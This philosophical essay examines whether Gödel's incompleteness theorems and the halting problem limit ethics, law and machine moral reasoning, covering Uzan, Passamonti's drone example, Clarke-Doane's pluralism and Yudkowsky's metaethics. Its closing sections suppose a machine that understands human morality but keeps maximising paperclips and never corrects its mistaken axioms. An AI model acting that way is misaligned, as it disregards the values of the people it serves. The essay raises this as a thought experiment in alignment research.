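The philosopher Elad Uzan applies the theorems to morality in "The incompleteness of ethics", an Aeon essay that (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* quotes at length. Uzan compares ethical theories with physical ones, since a utilitarian derives verdicts from the principle of maximising wellbeing much as Newton derived predictions from a few laws of motion. AI is well suited to working out such consequences but, in Uzan's view, it applies moral principles without producing new ones. Uzan asks whether there are true ethical propositions that no machine could ever prove, and argues that Gödel's theorems have deep consequences for ethics and for the design of machines that reason about it.

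American legal scholars had a similar debate around 1990. Brown and Greenberg (1992), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Law*, argued that for any reasonably powerful formal version of the law, one can construct a proposition it cannot resolve. They concluded that nobody can automate legal reasoning, which must ultimately depend on human judgement.

Saunders (1993), in *Realism, Ratiocination, and Rules*, doubted that Gödel's theorem carries over to law. The proof works because Gödel found a way to express statements about arithmetic within arithmetic. To repeat it for law, one would have to embed legal English in the law, and Saunders was not sure what that would mean. Having some laws that are about other laws is not enough. A formal tax code could avoid this objection, because it would contain arithmetic and Gödel's construction would apply. But the undecided statement might then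 be about whole numbers and have no effect on the tax anyone owes.

Another objection is that legal English is too imprecise for theorems of logic to apply to it. Ken Kress raised it against Anthony D'Amato, who had drawn conclusions about law from a different theorem. D'Amato replied that this imprecision would also make the law indeterminate. He may be right, but the indeterminacy would then come from vague language, and explaining it would not require a theorem about arithmetic.

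Incompleteness also doesn't prevent automation. If a claimant cannot derive a right to compensation from the law, a court can dismiss the claim, and software could follow the same rule. Saunders adds that the theorem would at most show that some cases are hard, since many statements in arithmetic are provable. *Godel and Langdell* (Dow, 1993), a direct reply to Brown and Greenberg, traced the law's indeterminacy to a different source. Dow thought "the law" is really several separate sets of norms, and that legal theory has to work out how to choose among them.

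### A button that starts a program

Gödel's theorems apply to a moral theory that contains arithmetic. Suppose that pressing a button gives Ann a pleasant evening and starts a computer that never wears out. The computer goes through every possible proof from ZFC, shortest first. If it finds a proof that 0 = 1, it halts and gives the nearest person a shock far worse than Ann's evening was good.

A moral theory could consist of ZFC, a description of this device, and the axiom that an act is right exactly when it does more good than harm. Pressing the button is then right if and only if the program never halts. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but by the second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. The additions to ZFC prove no new mathematics, so the theory cannot prove that pressing the button is right. It cannot prove that pressing is wrong either, unless ZFC proves the false statement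 that the program halts. Adding the consistency of ZFC as an axiom would settle this case, but one could build another button whose program searches for a contradiction in the extended set of axioms.

So any such theory leaves some true moral statements that it cannot prove, as Uzan suspected. But the ethical part is easy, because everyone who accepts the theory agrees that pressing the button is right if the program runs forever and wrong if it halts. They lack only a proof of whether it halts. A theory of another subject, such as gardening, would have the same gap if its answers depended on what the program does.

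Anyone can still decide without the proof. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, argues that we have exactly as much reason to believe G as to believe that the axioms are consistent. So Ann has as much reason to think the button harmless as she has to trust ZFC, which most mathematicians trust a great deal. The problem would disappear if the shock could come only within the next hundred years, because the computer could take only finitely many steps in that time, and the theory could in principle prove the outcome step by step.

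### Moral theories that leave nothing undecided

The logician Juliette Kennedy told Wolchover that Gödel's theorems show we will always fail to master the conceptual order, in mathematics or any other domain. Taken literally, this is too strong, because some useful theories are complete.

A moral theory might rank options for Ann and Bob by 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are their utilities. To express its claims, we need to add, multiply and compare real numbers, and to make statements about all of them. Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers in this language is complete, and in 1948 he published a method that a computer can use to decide whether any statement in the language is true.

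The method removes each "for every" and "there is" by working out when the rest of the statement holds. For example, is there always an equal option (*c*, *c*) exactly as good as (*a*, *b*)? There is, because the requirement 2*a* + *b* = 3*c* is always met by *c* = (2*a* + *b*)/3. Can moving some utility *d* from Ann to Bob ever be an improvement? It cannot, because the score changes from 2*a* + *b* to 2(*a* − *d*) + (*b* + *d*), which is lower by *d*. Tarski's method answers every such question for any fixed, finite group whose weights are fractions. It also covers a planner who multiplies utilities.

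Every whole number is a real number, yet the real numbers have a complete theory and the whole numbers do not. This is because no formula in Tarski's language picks out the whole numbers. Any condition on a single real number that can be written in the language holds on a finite collection of intervals and separate points, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points. One can state that 2 + 3 = 5, but not that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor.

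Tarski also proved that a version of Euclid's geometry is complete and decidable. Gödel's theorems therefore do not apply to the subject that philosophers such as Spinoza took as their model for ethics. Even some theories about whole numbers are complete. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and this arithmetic is enough to compare the vote totals of two candidates.

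Population ethics is different because the number of people can vary. On the total view, one can add and multiply by comparing populations. Combining two groups of people at welfare level 1 adds their sizes. To multiply 3 by 4, one can find the welfare level at which one person is exactly as good as four people at level 1. Three people at that level are exactly as good as 12 people at level 1. A theory with general statements about population sizes and welfare levels therefore contains arithmetic, so no list of axioms that a computer could produce implies everything that is true on the total view.

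However, the total view settles how any two given populations compare if their welfare levels are fractions, because a planner can calculate both totals. Only some general statements remain undecided. For example, given any true axioms that a program can list, there are equations that have no whole-number solutions, although the axioms cannot prove this. Such an equation can be translated into the claim that populations related in a certain complicated way are never equally good, but nobody has a moral conviction about that claim.

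### Axioms that settle too little

Incompleteness is often harmless, and sometimes deliberate. A group is a collection of things with a way of combining any two of them, such as the whole numbers (including negative ones) with addition, or the rotations of a cube with one rotation following another. The axioms require that it makes no difference how one brackets a series of combinations, that some member changes nothing, and that every member has one that undoes it. They leave open whether the order of combination matters, because mathematicians wanted axioms that fit both addition, where it doesn't, and rotations of a cube, where it does. Mathematicians can also make the axioms complete, most simply by adding that the group has only one member.

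Nobody can complete arithmetic in this way, because every consistent extension whose axioms a computer could list is also incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory with this property "essentially incomplete".

The usual examples of open moral questions resemble the question of order in group theory. Anonymity and the Pareto principle leave many comparisons of welfare levels open, but adding the total view settles them. In Sidgwick's example, the rule about keeping promises may not cover a promise obtained by a lie, but one can add a clause about lies. People disagree about which axiom or clause to add, much as Dow thought lawyers must choose between sets of norms. Gödel's theorems have no bearing on that choice.

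The phrase "true but unprovable", which people often apply to G, also fits these questions badly. Logicians call G true because its truth follows from the consistency of the axioms. The consistency of a moral code is no reason to think that a promise obtained by a lie is binding, or that it is not. The question is closer to the continuum hypothesis in this respect, since the consistency of ZFC is no evidence for or against that either.

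### The halting problem and the drone

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti, 2024) relies on the halting problem instead of Gödel's theorems. The two are closely related. If a listable set of true axioms settled whether each program halts, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through the proofs until it found the answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it, so no such set of axioms exists.

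Passamonti's argument is about machines that infer moral principles from data and apply them to new situations. Such a machine has to determine whether a possible action has some moral property and fits the machine's earlier commitments. Passamonti illustrates the difficulty with a military drone:

1. The drone has commitments to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. It has settled on striking a base that houses enemy aircraft.
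2. Civilians gather at the base, apparently as human shields, and the drone has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will carry out the strike without having decided to.
3. To exclude this, one would need a "Moral Checking Machine" that could tell in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. The halting problem makes such a machine impossible.
4. A moral agent must be able to make a new decision in every situation. Nobody can guarantee that the drone will, so it is not a moral agent.

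The third step misapplies Turing's theorem, which rules out a single checker that can determine for every program whether it halts. Programmers can still prove that a particular program halts, and often do. An engineer could also guarantee a timely decision by making the drone abort the strike, sparing the civilians, if it has not decided within two seconds.

Many machines that learn from data do not need a timer. A standard neural network carries out a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each output. A language model can write out long chains of reasoning, but its developers can limit their length. Learning from data does not by itself make a program run forever, yet Passamonti applies the conclusion to neural networks and to any future model that acquires its moral knowledge from data.

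A timer ensures that the drone makes a decision, but the decision may still be a bad one. If the drone has a finite number of possible sensor readings and a fixed time limit, one could in principle test its response to every reading, but there would be far too many. This practical difficulty is more serious than the halting problem. Passamonti mentions a similar argument by Stenseke that moral problems are computationally intractable because there are so many combinations of choices.

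Passamonti also writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", even if only to continue with the strike. But people sometimes freeze, and nobody can prove that a particular officer will decide in time. If being a moral agent required such a guarantee, humans would not be moral agents either.

### Can anyone know that a moral system is consistent?

By the second theorem, a consistent moral system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This gives little reason to distrust the system, because such a proof would offer little assurance. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, including that they are consistent. The theorem does not rule out proving the system's consistency by other means.

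Many sets of moral axioms are easy to prove consistent. Suppose we want a ranking of outcomes for Ann and Bob that is complete and transitive and satisfies anonymity and the Pareto principle. Ranking outcomes by total welfare satisfies all four axioms, so nobody can derive a contradiction from them. The ranking is a model of the axioms, just as Klein's disc is a model of Lobachevsky's geometry, and the argument assumes only that the theory of the real numbers is consistent.

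If the moral system includes arithmetic, exhibiting a ranking can reduce the question of its consistency to whether arithmetic is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers and cannot be justified in ordinary arithmetic. Raatikainen considers the evidence for the consistency of elementary arithmetic overwhelming. The evidence is much weaker for some of the strongest axioms of set theory, which seem to describe a consistent notion and have not yet led to a contradiction. A moral theory that relied on those axioms would be open to the same doubt, but it is hard to think of one that needs them.

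Consistency is a low standard in any case. A moral system that ranks outcomes as better the more suffering they contain is as consistent as one that ranks them by total welfare. A developer who has proved that a machine's moral axioms are consistent still has to find out whether the axioms are acceptable and whether the machine follows them.

### Do human judges escape?

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later made similar claims. They reasoned that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement like G that the machine cannot prove but people can see is true. If they were right, perhaps human judges could also see moral truths that no machine could derive.

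Most logicians reject this argument. People can prove that if the axioms are consistent, G is true, but so can a machine that uses those axioms. To conclude that G is true, a person would also have to see that the axioms are consistent, and even experts get this wrong. Raatikainen names Gottlob Frege, Alonzo Church and W. V. Quine among the distinguished logicians whose theories turned out to be inconsistent. Quine's 1940 book ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for its own system. Rosser later derived a contradiction from that system, so its version of G was false.

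A person who trusts a list of axioms can extend it by adding the claim that the list is consistent. But a computer program can do the same, and can repeat the step with each longer list. Solomon Feferman worked out several ways to describe everything that someone who accepts given axioms ought also to accept. For ordinary arithmetic, they all led to the same theorems about whole numbers, and a formal system can prove all of those theorems.

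In 1951 Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human being could ever solve. He admitted that his theorems do not prove that the mind surpasses machines, but he believed it does, because he thought reason would be irrational if it led people to ask questions it could not answer. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

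Even if Gödel was right about the mind, the advantage he described is in solving equations, which is of little use to a judge. It is more valuable for a judge to notice something the rules left out, such as that a promise was obtained by a lie. Uzan's view that AI only applies existing principles would put machines at a disadvantage here, but Gödel's theorems do not support that view, because they limit only what follows from a given list of axioms. A language model trained on human judgements has no such list, and it may contradict itself from one answer to the next, as people do. A supervisor who accepts transitivity, but whose choices among Arrhenius's populations form a cycle, is not reasoning from consistent axioms, so Gödel's theorems do not apply to that supervisor's judgements either.

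## If rival axioms are equally consistent, can they all be true?

Every consistent list of moral axioms has rivals that are just as consistent. One list ranks outcomes by total welfare and another by average welfare, and logic alone cannot refute either. Mathematicians were once in the same position with geometry, but hardly any still ask whether Euclid or Lobachevsky was right. Physicists can ask which geometry fits the space we live in, but as pure mathematics each geometry is true of its own kind of space. Pluralists hold that the same goes for other subjects, so that rival consistent axioms are all true, each of its own subject matter.

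### Many universes of sets

Hamkins's multiverse view is a form of pluralism about sets. He thinks each concept of set has its own universe, and that all these universes are as real as the single one that other set theorists believe in. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, compares this with the philosopher Mark Balaguer's view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Such objects take up no space, so one cannot displace another. Balaguer can still call 2 + 2 = 4 true without qualification, because people who do arithmetic have the same numbers in mind. People's idea of a set may be too imprecise to pick out one universe in the same way.

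Pluralism is a stronger claim than Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in 1929 and which states that every consistent set of axioms has a model. (This doesn't conflict with his incompleteness theorems, which concern statements that are true in some models of the axioms and false in others.) Klein's disc, for example, is a model of Lobachevsky's geometry, but its "lines" are chords of a Euclidean circle, so even someone who thought that only Euclid's geometry was true could accept it. A pluralist believes that there are also spaces whose real straight lines behave as Lobachevsky described.

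In *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane draws the same distinction for sets. Anyone who accepts standard set theory must agree that a consistent rival has a model built from standard sets, perhaps with a new meaning for "member". The pluralist adds that the rival is true when its words mean what they appear to mean. This addition is hard to express in the language of set theory, and Clarke-Doane has since wondered whether pluralism is an attitude of tolerance rather than a claim.

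Pluralism about every consistent theory would have strange results. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem so is ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. Ann's button starts a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If both theories were true, that program would halt in one universe and run forever in another. Clarke-Doane avoids this result by making an exception for arithmetic, where he thinks there is only one truth.

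In the Mindscape podcast episode *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, the physicist Sean Carroll suggests that every mathematical truth, even in arithmetic, has the form "if you accept these axioms, you get these theorems". For example, one plus one is 2 under the usual axioms but 0 in a system whose only numbers are 0 and 1. Clarke-Doane replies that what follows from a list of axioms is itself the same kind of question as those in arithmetic, so if arithmetic had only "if-then" truths, there would be no plain fact about whether a theory is consistent.

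Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, explains why a physicist should worry if there are no plain facts about consistency. An inconsistent theory predicts everything, so there would also be no plain facts about whether an experiment supports a theory. Carroll answers that whether a theorem-proving machine would ever print a contradiction is a question about the physical world. But nobody will run such a machine forever, so the question is about what would happen if someone did, and no observation of the actual world can settle that.

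### When ethics resembles set theory

Clarke-Doane's comparison between ethics and set theory works only if pluralism about sets is false. If there is one true set theory, the two subjects are alike in three ways:

- Consistency does not guarantee truth. Most consistent set theories are false, and so are most consistent ethical theories.
- Few important axioms are self-evident.
- People therefore have to choose axioms by reflective equilibrium.

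If every consistent set theory is true, none of these likenesses holds. A mathematician who had grown up with different axioms would have had true beliefs about different sets. Clarke-Doane calls beliefs "safe" if the people who hold them could not easily have had false ones instead. So beliefs about sets are safe as long as people could not easily have had inconsistent ones. Moral beliefs don't seem safe, because people disagree so widely about ethics without contradicting themselves.

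Pluralism also makes axioms easier to know, since a set theorist who knows that a list of axioms is consistent also knows that it is true of some sets. Asking whether the Axiom of Choice is true becomes like asking whether the parallel postulate is true. The answer shows which sets the speaker means. Mathematicians then only have to work out what follows from each list.

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane uses this ease of knowledge to argue for pluralism. Set theorists could easily have found other axioms natural, so if only one list is true, it is a mystery how they came to believe it. The argument has less force against someone who doubts that the list they believe is true.

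### Goodness and shgoodness

Clarke-Doane then asks what would happen if pluralism were true of ethics too. Besides goodness there would be "shgoodness", which obeys different axioms, and a similar property for every other consistent ethical theory. This is in one way easier to believe than pluralism about sets, because set theory needs special objects, whereas ethics needs only properties of ordinary people and acts. Nobody doubts, for example, that some policies raise total welfare and others raise average welfare.

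Suppose planners must choose between 11 billion people at a welfare of 48 and 10 billion at a welfare of 50. The first option is better on the total view, and the second is better on the average view.

1. Suppose that the total view is the truth about which outcomes are better, and that the planners know this. They know that the larger population is better.
2. The average view is the truth about a different relation, better\*. The planners know that the smaller population is better\*.
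3. They can adopt only one policy, so they can still ask whether to choose what is better or what is better\*.
4. It doesn't help to point out that they ought to choose what is better. By the rival standard, they ought\* to choose what is better\*.
5. Learning about better\* did not make the original fact any less true. If the two facts together leave open what to do, then the original fact did not settle it alone.

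Clarke-Doane concludes that normative facts, meaning facts about what is good or what people ought to do, do not settle what to do. He calls his argument the New Open Question Argument, after G. E. Moore's claim that someone can know all the descriptive facts about a thing and still wonder whether it is good. This problem does not arise in mathematics, because a geometer can study both Euclid's plane and Lobachevsky's.

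The planners are willing to follow a standard but don't know which one to follow, so their problem is different from failing to do what they know they ought to do. Clarke-Doane thinks that once they have all the facts, only a decision can settle the question. On this view, practical questions need a single answer even though the facts don't determine one.

The last step is the weakest. In deductive logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, but in practical reasoning it can. A traveller can use a timetable to settle when to leave for the station until she hears about a strike. Similarly, knowing what is better might settle what to do for planners who have never thought of better\*. Clarke-Doane admits that this law of logic does not strictly apply here, since a decision is not a statement. The argument may therefore show only that people who have considered a rival standard can no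 longer rely on the facts alone.

### Can a moral realist be a pluralist?

Moral realists hold that some moral statements are true regardless of anyone's opinions. Critics such as J. L. Mackie have argued that deep moral disagreement makes this hard to believe. David Enoch replies that when people disagree about arithmetic, we assume that someone has made a mistake, and that moral realists may assume the same about ethics.

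Jonas objects that mathematical realists have another explanation, which moral realists lack. Woodin's proposed axiom would make the continuum hypothesis true. Stevo Todorcevic and Justin Moore prefer axioms that enlarge the universe of sets, and the strongest of these, Martin's maximum, makes the hypothesis false. If pluralism is correct, both sides can be right about different sets, and they disagree only about which sets are most beautiful or useful to study.

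Jonas claims to have shown only that pluralism is coherent, not that it is true. That is enough to show that a realist about mathematics need not think one side of every dispute is mistaken. But if Woodin is right that there is a single universe of sets, one side of the dispute over the continuum hypothesis is still wrong.

Jonas argues that moral realists cannot follow the same route. In Jonas's example, Peter thinks people who murder for pleasure should be executed, and Mary thinks they should be imprisoned for life. Perhaps each is right about a different "moral universe". If a moral universe consists of a culture's norms, moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. If it consists of facts independent of attitudes, Jonas replies, realism implies that only one such universe is correct.

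That reply comes close to assuming that pluralism is false. A realist could believe in many properties like rightness, all independent of opinion, and hold that the English word "right" refers to one of them. Jonas's stronger argument is that moral language is for coordinating action, and a court cannot both execute and spare the same murderer. Still, needing one answer doesn't make any answer true, just as drivers need to agree on a side of the road even though neither side is correct.

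Franklin defends a realist parallel by rejecting pluralism in both subjects. In his view, the parallel postulate does not support pluralism, because it is not a complete statement until someone specifies the plane. "The plane has finitely many points" is true of a plane with seven points and false of Euclid's, and this shows nothing deep about truth. Set theorists, by contrast, intend to talk about one thing, sets. If they cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, perhaps there are no very large sets, or nobody knows anything about them. A pluralist can agree with Franklin about planes but will answer that "set" is no better specified than "plane".

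Franklin, who compares ethics with the secure parts of mathematics, admires Archimedes' proof of the law of the lever because it draws a substantial conclusion from symmetry. A weightless beam extends three units on each side of a pivot, with a weight of 2 one unit to the left and a weight of 1 two units to the right. If we flatten each weight like clay, evenly around the spot where it sat, the heavier one covers four units of the beam and the lighter one covers the other two. Together they form an even layer from end to end, so the beam must balance.

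In ethics, Franklin gives the equality of persons a role similar to that of the beam's symmetry. Rawls's veil of ignorance, for example, puts the people who choose principles of justice in symmetrical positions. But the lever proof also assumes that flattening a weight does not change its effect on the beam, which symmetry alone does not guarantee. Ethics needs extra assumptions too, because anonymity leaves many comparisons open and rival theories settle them differently.

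Franklin also thinks ethics is mainly about what has worth rather than what to do, so an argument about decisions does not directly affect it. He accepts that there are logical gaps between the value of an ecosystem and a reason not to vandalise it, and between that reason and a decision. He holds that each still bears on the next, but Clarke-Doane's challenge is to explain how.

### When is another "ought" a serious rival?

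In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) agrees that pluralism matters for ethics but thinks Clarke-Doane makes rivals too easy to find. Suppose that people ought+ to do whatever they ought to do, except help someone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but nobody wonders on a Thursday whether to follow it instead of ought. The planners might dismiss better\* in the same way, because it is not what they care about.

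To construct a rival that is harder to dismiss, Eklund imagines a community whose word "ought" guides decisions just as ours does but applies to different acts. This difference must come from what their word means, not only from their beliefs. We can then wonder whether to use our concept or theirs, but the question is hard to put into words. If we ask which we ought to use, the answer is ours, but if we ask which we ought\* to use, the answer is theirs. If we avoid both words and ask only for descriptive facts, we have changed the subject. Eklund uses the term "ardent realists" for people who believe that the question has a correct answer, whatever anyone thinks.

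Such a community may not be possible. Perhaps any word with that role refers to what people really ought to do. The community would then have false beliefs about what it ought to do, rather than true beliefs about something else. PhilPeople's *Seungsoo Lee* summarises Lee's argument that a world with both ought facts and ought-like facts is inconsistent, because of a limit on what can count as ought-like. If Lee is right, the planners never face two serious standards at once.

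Eklund also asks what it means to "settle" what to do. If it means becoming motivated to act, many philosophers already agree that knowing what one ought to do is not enough. If it means finishing one's reasoning, concluding "I ought to do this" may well settle it. And if "this is what to do" is one more judgement, there could be a rival judgement about what to do\*. Clarke-Doane can exclude the rival by treating the answer as a decision, but then the need for one answer shows only that people can't do two incompatible things at once, not that any decision is correct.

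Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts that a commitment or intention, not another fact, settles the question. So Clarke-Doane and Eklund disagree less about what normative facts can do than about whether those facts leave a real question open.

Sarah McGrath replies to Clarke-Doane that some facts clearly do settle a question of this kind. For example, if we know that it will rain, that settles whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane answers that even here something more than the fact is needed. Likewise, someone can accept "P" and "if P then Q" and still ask whether to infer Q, because that rule fails in some consistent logic. But Clarke-Doane's answer makes the argument less threatening to ethics in particular. If no fact settles even what to believe, normative facts are no worse off than weather forecasts, which people find useful.

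McGrath also suggests that goodness may have no near-duplicates, just as some philosophers think consciousness has none. Clarke-Doane thinks that even then we could still ask whether to consult goodness at all. To decide whether to save a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. McGrath proposes that moral theories might instead explain why the things to do are the things to do. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology. But knowing why one should save a drowning child could help people decide less clear cases.

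The philosopher Paul Horwich accepts that moral truth has no practical importance, and thinks this may be why nobody has established how to justify moral beliefs. He thinks science justifies mathematical beliefs. Clarke-Doane rejects that contrast, partly because modern physics offers no clear line between mathematical and physical things. He adds that Horwich's view would explain why moral disputes persist. People who lack evidence about a matter of fact should become agnostic, but they still have a reason to argue if they want different things done.

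### A being with other axioms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, treats morality as a subject that axioms could specify. According to LessWrong's *Metaethics*, he believes that each person's moral thinking is at least potentially about a "logical" subject matter, so moral statements can be true or false. He also believes that different people can mean largely the same subject by "morality", but that some possible minds could understand moral truths without finding them compelling.

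On this view, a machine that uses "right" for whatever produces the most paperclips refers to something different from what people call right, so it is not mistaken about what people mean. In the same way, a geometer who describes Lobachevsky's lines is not making mistakes about Euclid's. The machine could correctly predict every human moral judgement and still go on making paperclips.

Clarke-Doane can also accept that the machine's statements are true of its own subject, but disagrees with Yudkowsky about people who know about both subjects. On Yudkowsky's view, they can say that they should do what is right, because "should" belongs to the same subject as "right", and the machine's alternative gives them no reason to act. Clarke-Doane thinks they still have to decide what to do after saying this, since the machine can give the same kind of answer in its own vocabulary.

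On Yudkowsky's view, part of a developer's task in choosing a machine's values is to find out which axioms match what people mean by "right". The developer can get this factual question wrong. A machine with the wrong axioms might never correct them, because it could find that all its claims are true of the subject those axioms describe.

It may be impossible to find a single list of axioms that fits everyone. A supporter of the total view and a supporter of the average view seem to disagree, but if their axioms differ, they could be talking about different subjects. If they do share a subject, something other than their stated axioms must determine what it is. A list can also be too short to pick out one subject, just as ZFC leaves open which sets satisfy it. The overlap between people's moral ideas may be enough for a machine to learn that torture is wrong, but not how many people there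 should be.

If Clarke-Doane is correct, the developer would still have to decide which values to give the machine after learning exactly what everyone means by "right". The developer could not justify that choice just by showing that the machine's moral beliefs are true, since a machine with very different values might also have true beliefs about its own version of goodness. It doesn't follow that every choice is equally good, because that would be another claim about goodness.

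Both views undermine the hope that a capable enough machine would discover the right values by proof and then adopt them. If every consistent ethical theory is true of something, a perfect reasoner could derive the theorems of all of them without getting closer to choosing one. On Yudkowsky's view, the machine could prove every truth about right and wrong and still be indifferent to them.

The hope is not much safer if there is only one true ethics. The machine would still need a way to recognise the true axioms, and consistency alone would not identify them. Reflective equilibrium might help, but it starts from particular judgements, and a machine that started from different ones could reach different axioms without making a logical error. Even if it found the right axioms, it would also have to care about following them.
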